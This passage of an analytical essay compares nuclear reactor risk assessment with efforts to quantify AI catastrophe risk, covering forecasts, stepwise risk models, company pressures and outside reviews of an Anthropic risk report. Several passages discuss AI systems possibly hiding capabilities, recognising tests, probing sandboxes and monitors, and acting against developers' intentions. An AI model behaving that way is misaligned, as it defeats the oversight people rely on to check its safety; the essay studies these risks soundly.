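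Lochbaum was right that these assumptions mostly make the calculated risk too low, but he seldom showed by how much. He also misapplied the NRC's safety goals by treating a limit on the risk to people living near a plant as a national allowance of about 95 deaths a year.

### Twin plants with different risks

Lochbaum's case studies give a better idea of the size of the errors. If two plants are nearly identical, large differences between their assessments probably come from the analysts.

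| Plants | What they share | How their assessments differ |
|---|---|---|
| Callaway (Missouri) and Wolf Creek (Kansas) | Blueprints and materials | Some events 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway |
| Indian Point 2 and 3 (New York) | Designer and site | Core damage frequency 27 percent higher at unit 3 |
| Sequoyah and Watts Bar (Tennessee) | Basic design and owner | One core damage accident in 26,525 years at Sequoyah; first 3,030 and later 12,500 at Watts Bar |

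The comparison between Callaway and Wolf Creek is the most damaging to the case for risk-informed regulation. At Callaway, the most likely cause of core damage was a burst pipe that flooded a room full of electrical equipment. The same flood in the same room at Wolf Creek was one-tenth as likely to damage the core. A small break in a pipe connected to the reactor vessel ranked fifth at Callaway and eighteenth at Wolf Creek. Owners use such rankings to decide which equipment needs less attention, so these differences cast doubt on comparisons between risks as well as on estimates of total risk.

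The two Indian Point PRAs support the practitioners. The teams built their event trees and fault trees differently, yet their totals differed by only 27 percent, which is very close for a PRA. Their estimates for individual accidents differed more, including by 89 percent for one type of coolant leak.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owned Sequoyah and Watts Bar, cut its estimate for Watts Bar to about a quarter of the original. Lochbaum compared this to waving a magic wand that looked like a pencil eraser. He did not say which assumptions the owner had changed, so he could not show that the first estimate was better. But the revision brought the plant below 1 in 10,000, the threshold that Regulatory Guide 1.174 later set for larger relaxations, and an owner who benefits from a lower estimate should have to explain the change.

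Lochbaum's strongest evidence concerned a backup system that shuts down a boiling water reactor by injecting a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The owner of the Susquehanna plant calculated that it would fail 1 time in 16,666. At that rate, with 35 such reactors testing the system every one to three months, the country should have seen one failure every 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum found three failures reported in 20 months, including one at Susquehanna. If the calculated rate had applied to every plant, the chance of three or more in that time would have been less than 1 in 80,000.

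The comparison is rough, because Lochbaum applied one plant's estimate to all the others, and regulators may call a system inoperable when it could still partly work. But one report described a system at the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan that had been useless for 13 to 18 years because of a severed pipe that routine tests had not found. The arithmetic in the earlier pump example assumes that each test reveals any hidden fault.

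### What standards and peer review repaired

When Lochbaum wrote, the NRC had neither written nor endorsed a formal standard for PRAs, and reactor owners defined core damage differently. He wanted a minimum standard, regular updates, publication of the assessments and inspections to check them. Until then, he said, the NRC should not use PRA results to decide what was acceptable.

The engineering profession and the NRC met some of these demands. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a PRA standard in 2002, and that November the NRC drafted its own guidance, *An Approach for Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results*. Under this system, engineers from outside a plant check its assessment against the standard and list the faults they find. Later versions of the standard also cover fires, earthquakes and floods.

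Peer review works well against inconsistent definitions and outdated models, which cause much of the difference between twin plants' risk estimates. It is less effective against undiscovered design errors, because reviewers check a model based on the analysts' understanding of the plant. The standard for core damage also excludes the spent fuel pool, and owners do not publish their full models. Regulatory Guide 1.174 acknowledges that nobody could yet calculate how organizational performance affects a plant's risk.

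In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2017) acknowledged that methods and data had improved greatly but argued that the results had not. He compared the industry's and the NRC's risk estimates for the same events. The industry's figures averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten most serious events of 1969 to 1979 and 12.7 percent for ten serious violations since 2000, so he concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed.

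Lochbaum's own figures suggest that the gap between the industry's and the NRC's estimates shrank, if the Three Mile Island meltdown is left out of the older group. Both sides gave that event 100 percent because it had happened. For the other nine older events, the industry's estimates averaged only 2 percent of the NRC's, a gap of about 50-fold, compared with 8-fold in the recent group. Lochbaum chose recent violations that the NRC had placed in its two most serious categories. This leaves out cases in which the NRC's estimate was low, so it probably exaggerates the recent gap.

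But even an 8-fold gap matters for decisions, because the middle row of the NRC's table spans only a factor of 10. A request could pass or fail depending on who does the calculation.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC had to make such a decision about the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers at another plant had found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the top of the reactor vessel. If a cracked nozzle broke off, it would leave a hole in the vessel. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor in the spring.

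The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency agreed to let it run until February 16, 2002. Its decision relied partly on a risk estimate that a nozzle was unlikely to break and that, if one did, emergency pumps would probably keep the core covered with water.

In March, workers repairing a nozzle found a large cavity in the vessel's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining remained at that spot, and it was not designed to hold the pressure.

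The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the company money. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, criticized the risk argument. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so it had borrowed its guidance on license changes. It had not always followed that guidance and had generally failed to document how it applied it. The risk estimate was too low but still exceeded the level the agency normally accepted.

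These findings support UCS on one important point. The analysts had considered a broken nozzle but not a corroded lid. This omission could not cancel out when one total was subtracted from the other, because the delay gave the acid more time to corrode the lid.

But the NRC would have refused the delay if it had strictly applied its numerical limit. The corrosion had also gone on for years under the ordinary rules, and FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections. Davis-Besse is therefore better evidence that an agency under commercial pressure may ignore its numerical limits than that those limits are too lax.

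### Did plants become less safe?

PRA also helped the NRC tighten rules. According to the 1995 policy statement, it contributed to requirements for plants that lose all alternating-current power and for reactors that fail to shut down when they should. In 1984 the NRC reported that almost every plant-specific PRA had found deficiencies in design or operation. Lochbaum cited this as proof that plants had flaws, but it also shows that analysts were using PRA to find them.

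The usual safety indicators improved too. In the early 1980s, the average American reactor shut down automatically several times a year because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s, this happened less than once a year, and the rate stayed low after the NRC began to approve risk-informed changes. Better operation also made plants more productive. The average refueling shutdown shortened from 101 days in 1990 to 51 in 1998.

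Much of this improvement came before Regulatory Guide 1.174, so the relaxed rules did not cause it. The indicators also cannot show that the changes were harmless. If the changes had raised the risk of core damage at each of 100 reactors by 1 in 100,000 per year, the country would have one extra core damage accident every 1,000 years on average. If the calculations understated the increase by a factor of 10, it would have one every 100 years. A few decades of good operation cannot rule out either rate.

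### The 2025 order and new reactors

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, one of four orders meant to speed up nuclear construction. It required the NRC to revise its regulations and set deadlines for licensing. According to POWER Magazine, the NRC had to replace qualitative safety tests with thresholds focused on "credible, realistic risks". Before the Reactor Safety Study, officials had dismissed the worst accidents as not credible.

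Three weeks later, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. Hanson said the president had acted without cause and contrary to law, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Moving past Sayre's Law on low-dose radiation*.

The new licensing rule, Part 53, followed in spring 2026. It is an optional alternative to the older rules, and Morgan Lewis describes it as less prescriptive. It lets designers use risk analyses to determine their safety and security requirements, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). The NRC expects reviews to take 18 months or less and says the cost of an application could fall by half.

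Supporters of the rule reasonably argue that requirements written for water-cooled reactors can make little sense for a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt, and that an applicant would otherwise need many exemptions. But the practitioners' best argument for Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not apply to a new design, because there is no approved plant to compare it with. The NRC therefore has to rely more on the estimated total risk, the least trustworthy result of a PRA. New types of equipment also have few failure records.

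Independent review would be especially useful here. The NRC's trial guide *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* explains what makes such an assessment good enough for a licensing decision. It is meant partly to reduce the need for NRC staff to review the assessment in depth.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) has focused on the speed of the NRC's reviews and on reactor containment. The NRC had planned to finish reviewing a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in August 2026, but its staff issued their safety evaluation nine months early. UCS's *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* attributes the early evaluation to political pressure. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Edwin Lyman, UCS's director of nuclear power safety, accused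 the staff of ignoring serious problems or postponing them until the company applied for an operating license, when it might be too late to fix them. He also objected that the design has no physical containment and that its sodium coolant can catch fire.

In November 2026 the NRC permitted construction of four gas-cooled reactors at Long Mott, beside a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The headline of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors* calls the decision a sign of a "broken" regulator.

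Developers answer that these reactors need a different kind of barrier. Sodium coolant runs at low pressure, so a leak would not burst a building as steam might. The fuel at Long Mott consists of tiny particles, each coated to hold in radioactivity. These are sound engineering reasons, but without a conventional containment, more depends on whether the designers have understood the fuel and coolant correctly. A physical test of the coatings would be better evidence of that understanding than a low calculated release frequency.

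A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 could help or hurt on this point by letting companies support their applications with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors approved by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. In May, NIRS and Beyond Nuclear's *13 Organizations* (2026) argued that the proposed rule would let designs bypass safety reviews required by law, and 11 state attorneys general raised similar objections. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. If the NRC enforces these conditions, the rule could replace some assumptions with measurements.

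### Letting owners judge their own changes

The NRC also wants to change the rules for existing plants. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal published in July. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said regulations had not kept pace with new technology and the country's energy needs, and the proposal would remove unnecessary conservatism.

Owners can already make some changes without asking the NRC if the changes increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident no more than minimally. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the proposal would let them use quantitative risk results to show that a change meets this test. Owners with an acceptable program for checking their methods could also change some of those methods without NRC review.

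The proposal goes further than Regulatory Guide 1.174, under which the owner does the calculation but the NRC decides whether to accept it. Lochbaum's comparisons suggest that the industry's estimates for serious violations are often several times lower than the NRC's. Owners could reasonably reply that they know their plants best and that reviews of minor changes waste engineers' time. The proposal would be easier to defend if the NRC regularly recalculated a sample of the owners' results and published the differences.

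The NRC is also cutting back other checks. In March 2026 it approved a leaner program of routine inspections, the American Nuclear Society reported. In April the agency decided to phase out the mock attacks it ran at every plant every three years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). In November it narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

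The committee can still examine first-of-a-kind reactors, where its advice is probably most valuable. Routine inspections matter more for risk-informed changes at old plants, because they can reveal that a pump is failing more often than the owner predicted in its risk assessment. With fewer inspections, the NRC will have less evidence to judge whether the increases in risk it allowed were as small as the owners calculated.

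## Which objections return when people put numbers on AI catastrophe?

People put numbers on AI catastrophe in two ways. In a forecast by judgment, someone weighs the evidence and states a probability, such as a 3 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. In a risk model, analysts break one scenario into steps, estimate each step and combine the results, much as Rasmussen's team did for a reactor. The objections to reactor PRA apply differently to each method. For example, critics can't fault a forecaster for leaving a branch out of an event tree, because the forecaster doesn't use one. Nor can they fault a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks for its probability of extinction, because it doesn't give one.

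### Forecasts without a model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose basing policy on forecasts of AI catastrophe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They do not object to forecasting as research, but they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a probability alone does not provide one.

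A forecaster could justify a number by pointing to similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. Car insurers do this with the accident records of similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build an AI system far more capable than people, or to lose control of it.

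A forecaster could also reason from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but scientists can estimate the risk of one by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts and estimating how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, forecasters cannot use that to estimate whether people would lose control of it.

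Without a reference class or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", who specialize in accurate prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report both groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

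| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The high estimate among the experts is at least 100 times the low one among the superforecasters, and few participants changed their minds. The experts consulted for WASH-740 had disagreed even more, but the Reactor Safety Study replaced their guesses with many smaller estimates, some of which came from failure records. The tournament's forecasters mostly argued from imagined scenarios, with no quantitative model of how a catastrophe would unfold. (Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with insurance and asteroids, so the comparison with reactors is an inference.)

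### Can a track record show who is right?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy is not enough reason to trust a forecaster who cannot explain a number. They say a record of predicting elections would not make anyone believe the same person's prediction of an alien landing. They also argue that a track record cannot show whether a forecaster habitually exaggerates rare dangers.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first knows the true probability of every event and reports it. The second knows the same probabilities but never reports less than 1 percent, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1 percent. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need on the order of 100 million questions to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher under the logarithmic score,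 a standard grading formula. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. The numbers are this large because the second forecaster goes wrong on only 1 question in 100 and loses very little each time.

Their conclusion that nobody could detect the exaggeration is too strong. Most of the difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different questions, so that luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either formula. Graders could also examine the rare events separately. If a forecaster correctly gave each of 300 independent events a 1 percent chance, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none of them happened. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million would take about 30,000 questions,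 for the same reason that a few hundred reactor-years without a core melt prove little.

The argument about elections and aliens is harder to answer, because a forecaster might judge hundreds of rare floods and bankruptcies correctly and still know nothing about how an advanced AI system would behave.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages unsure forecasters to report higher numbers, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. These are reasons for caution, but they do not identify an error in any particular estimate, and neither did the 1974 complaint that reactor analysts earned their "bread and butter" from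 the nuclear industry.

Because the results would take so long to arrive, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Researchers have found that this works as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as judging the effects of Covid-19 policies. But where evidence is scarce, participants may copy the last published median. Their estimates would then converge without becoming more accurate.

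### What forecasters answer

Defenders of forecasting point out that people who refuse to give a number still make vaguer forecasts, such as calling a risk "negligible". Richard Heuer, who wrote about the psychology of intelligence analysis, asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common expressions of likelihood, and their answers for the same expressions differed greatly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026 and stated many of its conclusions in words rather than numbers. The report describes unknown severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning a hidden and general tendency to act against the developers' intentions, as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 1 in 1,000 and 80 percent. If such a model would cause a catastrophe unless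 something stopped it, the risk is then 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Another reader might take the same phrases to mean 1 in 50 and 60 percent, which gives 0.02 × 0.4, or 1 in 125, a risk 40 times as high.

Numbers do not remove this problem entirely. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the word for estimates about a thousandth as high. But because Khan gave a number, everyone could see that the disagreement was about what to call it.

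Forecasts can also show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion by the end of the year at 34 percent in mid-December, 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on February 11. Some news articles were still predicting that Russia would not invade. This is one success, and people could watch troops gathering at the border and learn the outcome within weeks, whereas nobody will be able to grade a forecast of human extinction.

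However, people who disagree about extinction may also disagree about something that could happen sooner. Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million and another thinks it is 10 percent. The first gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and the second gives it 80 percent. Events in the next few years could then be strong evidence against one of them. This would test their understanding of AI and cybersecurity, but not of the remaining steps from a blackout to extinction.

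Uncertainty also weakens confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people who want to limit others' freedom should carry the burden of proof, so they do not examine reasons why forecasts might be too low. This political argument about the burden of proof provides no evidence that the risk is small.

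The reader's point does not refute their practical proposal that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates. One possible example is a statement signed by more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes in a reading list. The statement asks for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. Preparing such tools would cost much less than stopping development, and they could be useful even if the risk turned out to be modest.

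Some forecasts from 2026 begin with measurements. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses evidence that AI is speeding up its own development at Anthropic. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone, though he also lists ways the forecast could fail, including bottlenecks and a decision to stop. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The measurements provide some of the evidence about the pace of AI that critics say forecasters lack, but they don't show whether people would lose control of the resulting systems, so that part of the forecast still depends on judgment.

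### Risk models built from steps

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, borrows openly from nuclear power and aerospace. Its method starts by classifying what could make an AI system dangerous. The main categories are the system's capabilities, its specialized knowledge, the access and tools it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm that a system causes by doing something well, such as deceiving people, and harm it causes by mistake.

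The assessors then trace a path from the system to the harm, working forward from the system's abilities and backward from the damage. They place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of 10 wide, and record their assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The wide bands partly address the objection about false precision, because assessors do not have to claim to know whether a risk is 3 or 4 in 1,000. The bands do not help if assessors put a risk in the wrong one or leave it out.

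SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on measuring AI risk, published a method in December 2025 that is closer to a reactor event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The analysts choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. They use historical data to estimate how often such attacks happen without help from AI, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results. They then ask experts how they would change each estimate given an AI system's scores on tests such as hacking exercises. Finally, as in NUREG-1150, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time.

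Small changes can matter. Suppose, for example, that an attack has three steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 0.2 to 0.3.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that try the attack | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that all three steps succeed | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.3³ = 0.027 |
| Successful attacks per year | 1.6 | 16.2 |
| Yearly damage at $10 million each | $16 million | $162 million |

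Damage rises tenfold, although no row above the last two rises by more than a factor of 3.4. An analyst can also see which change, such as making one of the steps harder, would help most.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, a weakness critics also found in the Reactor Safety Study's treatment of pumps and control rods. According to Jackson and colleagues, most AI risk models treat their estimates as independent, which is seldom justified. A system that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping it escape detection. Suppose experts consider it equally likely that AI makes the chance of success 0.1 at every step or 0.5 at every step. The average for each step is still 0.3, but the chance of completing all three is now (0.001 + 0.125) ÷ 2 = 0.063, more than twice the figure in the table, and the yearly damage rises to $378 million.

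Correcting for links between estimates takes more information than analysts usually have. Five estimates form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Jackson, Raman and others developed a method that represents these links as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items leading to it. An item that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply most of them by judgment.

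Jackson and colleagues drew their list of problems partly from a workshop with 22 experts. They cite the Reactor Safety Study as a particular inspiration but acknowledge that AI modeling is far from matching it. Some of them created the two methods they compare, which makes their admissions more credible. They warn that adding detail to a model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Tests can show whether a system has an ability, but not how often or how successfully criminals would use it. Few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons well enough to estimate the missing numbers.

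Some modelers ask AI systems to stand in for human experts. Early results agree fairly well with human estimates, but nobody knows how accurate the human estimates are. The method is also circular, since the analyst relies on the kind of system whose danger is in question. Likewise, in one section of Anthropic's report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models.

No one can yet check a complete model of AI catastrophe against events, because the catastrophes have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. The NRC, by contrast, could examine 19,400 event reports in its first precursor study. The workshop participants suggested testing parts of a model instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers a task with and without AI, then compare the difference in their success rates with the difference assumed in the model.

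They also thought that different models might identify the same precautions as most helpful even if their estimates of total damage differed. Nuclear practitioners make much the same case for PRA and have examples, such as the leaking pump seals at Zion. But PRAs for the nearly identical plants at Callaway and Wolf Creek ranked the same accidents differently, so AI modelers would need to test whether their models' rankings agree.

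### Can anyone list the ways an AI system could fail?

Rasmussen's team could list serious reactor accidents by working backward from a melting core, because every such accident had to pass through that physical state. Nobody has identified a comparable state for a general-purpose AI system. One catastrophe might begin when a criminal uses the system to design a weapon, and another when the system itself breaks into a computer network.

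Wisakanto and colleagues add that analysts cannot divide an AI system into parts with known failure rates. Engineers design a pump for a specific job, but an AI system's abilities come from training, and even its developers do not fully understand them. New training can change the system's behavior, and it may fail in ways that nobody foresaw. They compare the task to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

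AI modelers concede that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. The Lewis Committee said something similar about reactors, but thought analysts might still show that the omissions added little to the total risk. AI modelers cannot yet show this. Suppose the scenarios in a model add up to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If they cover nine-tenths of the total risk, the total is about 1 in 900, but if they cover only a tenth, it is 1 in 100. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought many current models gave only a lower bound on the risk. A company can use such a model to compare precautions, but not to show that a system is safe.

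Listing failure paths is more realistic when the question is narrow. SaferAI's researchers built their cyber models from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of the steps attackers use against computer networks. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control. For these risks, a broad classification like the one by Wisakanto and colleagues may at least prompt assessors to look in places they would have ignored. But it could also reassure them too much, since people shown an incomplete fault tree for a car rarely notice what is missing. One of the main claims in Anthropic's report, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is a claim about completeness, the hardest kind for an outsider to check.

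AI developers rely on barriers as well as analysis, as nuclear engineers do with containment buildings. Anthropic's report describes monitoring, protection for the files that contain its trained models, and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to limit what a system can reach. But a capable AI system might look for weak points in its barriers, which steam in a reactor cannot do. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and may realize more often that they are being tested. A barrier could therefore hold during a test but fail when the system has a better opportunity.

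### Companies in a hurry

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a test), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the sociologists' objection to AI, using examples such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. They argue that AI developers treat safety as a property of the model, to be improved with better tests and filters, even though accidents also arise from deadlines, incentives and poor communication. In their view, organizations often multiply small component probabilities, get a tiny result and then ignore the danger. Like Perrow in his theory of normal accidents, they stress that a system can fail even when every part works as designed.

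Kroll and colleagues give examples of how an organization can undermine its own risk assessment. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later rising rates set off the bank's collapse. At Facebook's parent company, according to a former employee, managers ignored internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Kroll and colleagues see similar conditions at AI companies that race to release products and don't let safety reviewers veto a launch.

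This objection applies to AI risk models at least as well as it did to PRAs. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, SaferAI's method includes estimates for attackers, their chances of success and the damage they do, but none for whether the developer rushed its testing. A rushed schedule could weaken the tests, the filters and the monitoring together, as poor maintenance can weaken different machines at a reactor. Multiplying the safeguards' separate chances of failure would then understate the risk.

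The NRC spent more than a decade trying to measure this kind of influence and gave up. Kroll and colleagues recommend safeguards instead of a number: critics with real authority, records that let investigators trace a decision, and protection for people who report problems. They also warn that these safeguards can become empty rituals, since a company may appoint an official skeptic and then ignore that person.

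One of their models is site reliability engineering, the practice large internet companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", a limit on failures such as time offline. When a service exceeds it, engineers can delay new features until they have fixed the problem. Executives can overrule them, but not without consequences. This approach appeals because the company commits to the limit before it is under pressure to exceed it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had a numerical limit but allowed the plant to run anyway. An error budget also works best for failures common enough to count, so engineers would see a decline in everyday reliability long before they learned anything about a catastrophe.

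Kroll and colleagues, like Perrow, choose their cases from known disasters, so those cases cannot show how much tight deadlines and impatient managers raise the risk.

They also reject the question of existential risk from AI, because they think hypothetical future systems distract from how harm arises in real ones. Their own history is a reason for caution, since one of their lessons is that organizations underestimate danger because they fail to imagine what could go wrong, and American officials once dismissed core melts as hypothetical. Present harms may still deserve more attention, but the hypothetical ones could still happen.

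### Who decides how much risk is tolerable?

Even a complete and accurate model would not determine how much danger people should accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have taken this decision for themselves. Their main concern is military AI, whose promoters, they say, cite a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify using systems that would fail established safety standards.

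Khlaaf and Myers West make the nuclear comparison themselves, using the work of Chauncey Starr, who later suggested an upper limit on reactor risk to the NRC. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to tolerate. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should do the measuring and leave the decision to others. He also observed that people care about how harm is distributed as well as its total. Someone with an ordinary sense of fairness may think it worse to disable one person for a year than 365 people for a day each, although the total is the same. Starr thought that military organizations and autocratic governments pay more attention to the total.

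The argument about authority is sound, but the history is less democratic than they suggest. The NRC's appointed commissioners adopted its safety goals after a debate in which the industry took a large part. Starr had worked on commercial reactors before he joined the utilities' research institute. Reactor safety goals are therefore a better example of writing down a standard so that others can challenge it than of letting the public choose one.

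AI has few such standards. Jackson and colleagues report that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to set thresholds for these risks, assess them and publish the results. The law defines how large a catastrophe must be to count, but developers still decide how likely it may become before they have to act. The NRC's safety goals, by contrast, set a limit on the added risk of death.

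Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is a warning about the speed of progress, not a limit on harm. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when it observes or expects its AI capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, and its August report lists a change to it since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a new standard, but the people who would bear the risk have no vote on the revision.

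The choice of decision rule matters even more than it did for reactors. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means an average of 80 million deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the higher estimate would seem to justify drastic measures, though nobody has a method for choosing between the two estimates. Some people also count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, so that even a tiny probability outweighs everything else.

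Rejecting the numbers does not necessarily lead to a more relaxed policy. Shrader-Frechette wanted governments to avoid the worst outcome when they impose a danger on people and nobody knows the probabilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk from AI, her rule would support the restrictions they oppose. They could answer, as supporters of nuclear power did about coal, that the alternative also has a worst case. For instance, slower progress in AI might delay a treatment for a deadly disease.

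### Outside reviewers and missing evidence

Reactor critics complained that only the industry and its regulator had enough information to check an assessment. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has done much of the outside checking of AI companies. METR (2025) reviewed a trial report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible. The reviewers saw unredacted drafts, but acknowledged that a developer determined to game the review could do so. METR (2026) later reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automating AI research, and issued an updated version of that review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

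Access and independence varied between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. But readers would never have seen a vetoed review, so the published ones may give too favorable a picture of how such reviews turn out.

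In November METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a more searching look at another part of the August report. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The disagreement was about how Anthropic had described an uncertain number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private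 figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was not false, but it left out the doubt that mattered most, because the company's threshold was 2. UCS had made the same complaint about the AEC's summaries of the Reactor Safety Study. (The parallel is an inference from the two episodes.)

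On the same day, METR released its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. According to Mowshowitz, its central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold falls in the middle of that range, so the estimate doesn't clearly show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, read the evidence as showing that it had. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it might cross the threshold imminently, and on November 10 it said that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

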